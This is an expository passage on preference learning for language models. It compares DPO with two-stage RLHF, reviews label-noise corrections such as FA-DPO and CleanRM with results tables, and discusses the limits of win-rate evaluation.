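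With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method beat DPO in 78% to 81% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue data, and by a modest margin on summaries. The dialogue result is one of the largest gains over DPO on data without added errors. But the method also beat DPO on film reviews whose labels followed Bradley–Terry exactly, where in theory it should have no advantage. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted those preferences poorly. The gain on dialogue could also come from better fitting, or from the extra answers that the auxiliary model labels.

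A December 2025 method corrects labels individually. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a rater first chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula and that something then reverses the label with probability ε. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice, their method, FA-DPO, minimizes

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

A second model estimates ε for each pair from features such as answer length and the language model's uncertainty. The label has no effect when ε is 0.5, and training favours the rejected answer when ε is above 0.5.

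The researchers trained Pythia-1B on two datasets with up to 40% of the labels reversed. They used a model based on the same kinds of features to choose which labels to reverse. The table shows win rates over the supervised model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Labels reversed | UltraFeedback: DPO | Best of five baselines | FA-DPO | HH_Golden: DPO | Best of five baselines | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
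| 0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 66.9% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 60.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 34.1% | 82.8% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 56.4% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 62.3% | 82.9% |
| 40% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 26.9% | 54.1% | 78.6% |

FA-DPO gained nothing without added errors. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The large gains appear on HH_Golden, after the researchers added the kind of error the method assumes. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, ordinary DPO still beat the supervised model 64% of the time, although its implied scores ranked only 52% of test pairs correctly.

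Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO recovers the right preferences if its estimates of ε, the probability that a label is reversed, are right, but comparisons alone can't guarantee that they are. If an answer wins 30% of the time, raters may prefer it 30% of the time with no labels reversed, or they may prefer it 80% of the time and have five-sixths of their labels reversed. FA-DPO can only distinguish these cases by assuming how ε depends on the features.

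Trusted labels provide outside information. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a preprint from October 2026, set aside 5% of the data as clean and use it to estimate how often good answers receive bad labels (μ) and bad answers receive good ones (ν). Both rates can differ from answer to answer. For an answer labelled good, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ν) · loss if good − μ · loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν),

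with a matching formula for answers labelled bad. Averaging over the possible labels gives exactly the loss on the true label, so the correction is sound when the two rates are right.

The paper's theorem about estimating those rates is less secure because it assumes that the distribution of corrected labels comes to match that of the true labels. When both error rates are 20%, the corrected labels are −0.33 and 1.33 and the true labels are 0 and 1, so the distributions can't match, although their averages can. Support for the estimates therefore has to come from the experiments.

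In those experiments, Pan and colleagues added simulated errors to labels on single answers. A Qwen3-8B policy trained with the corrected reward model scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 0.665 without correction and 0.749 with the strongest alternative. The method seems useful when a developer knows that many labels are wrong and can check some of them. However, Pan and colleagues used the datasets' original labels as the clean ones, so any mistakes the original raters shared would count as correct.

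### DPO and two-stage RLHF

DPO uses the policy as the reward model, with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the score, so any distortion from the preference formula directly changes the probabilities of the answers. In two-stage RLHF, developers can inspect or cap the scores before using them and stop policy training early. However, if the networks can represent any scores and any policy, the exact solutions of the two methods are the same, and a wrong formula harms both equally.

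DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model differ when the networks are limited. DPO computes the reward from the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. Ye and colleagues point out that DPO's model is therefore correctly specified only if some setting of the policy network's parameters reproduces the true reward. A policy may be able to write good answers without meeting this condition.

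In one example, the reference model gives short, medium and long answers equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. The policy can only shift towards longer or shorter answers, and each step up in length must multiply an answer's probability by the same factor. Raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and β is 1. In the data, 90% of comparisons are between short and medium answers and 10% are between short and long ones.

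| Method | Short | Medium | Long | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.67 |
| DPO | 22% | 32% | 46% | −1.06 |
| Two-stage RLHF with a flexible reward model | 61% | 27% | 12% | −0.09 |

Most comparisons favour the longer answer, so DPO raises the factor, which also makes the worst answers more common. In two-stage RLHF, the flexible reward model learns all three rewards, and policy optimization then finds the best compromise the policy can represent. But if the reward model could only add a fixed amount for each step in length, two-stage RLHF would produce exactly the same policy as DPO. The better method depends on which network is more limited. Real language models are far more flexible than this policy, so the example shows how the difference arises but gives little indication of its usual size.

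Even with a flexible policy, DPO's loss can fall while the policy's win rate also falls, as Zhang and Ranganath show. Suppose a policy gives a good answer 40% of the time, a mediocre one 40% and a terrible one 20%, and the data compare only the first two. If training changes these probabilities to 30%, 3% and 67%, the loss improves because the good answer is now ten times as likely as the mediocre one, but most of the policy's answers are now terrible. A developer who selects versions of the model by DPO loss could keep this one, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend measuring win rates.

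In Zhang and Ranganath's OpenAssistant experiment, DPO came close to its theoretical win rate when the KL penalty was strong and fell short when it was weak, while RLHF fell well short of its own. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers that raters chose, a simpler method that uses no formula for choice, performed as predicted. But even if raters ranked all answers strictly and without error, its exact solution would beat the starting model only two-thirds of the time. In theory, RLHF can reach the highest win rate, followed by DPO and then fine-tuning, but Zhang and Ranganath find that fine-tuning is the easiest to optimize and RLHF the hardest.

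### Reading the small gains

The simplest explanation is that the wrong assumptions do little harm. The experiment with the judge's own preferences supports this, but it would have given the same result if PPO had been too unreliable to benefit from a better preference model. Sun and colleagues avoided that problem by using best-of-N sampling, which involves no policy training. However, their classifiers outperformed Bradley–Terry because they handled noise better, not because they corrected a wrong formula.

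The tests may also be unable to detect the harm. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. Their proof requires an evaluation to average over prompts, answers and opponents, and to depend only on raters' preferences in each individual case. Those conditions exclude users' average satisfaction. In the college-admissions example, a chatbot that served users better on average by mentioning the Pell Grant would look much worse in a win-rate test than one trained with standard RLHF. Also, most of the judges in these studies were language models, which can share human raters' bias toward long or agreeable answers.

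Difficulty with optimization is the best-supported explanation for win rates on ordinary preference data, though the evidence comes mainly from one study of a small model. This explanation suggests that a developer who wants a higher win rate should first tune β, train with several random seeds and choose the policy with the highest win rate. A developer worried about minority users or errors that raters share would need a different measure of success to tell whether any of these methods helps.
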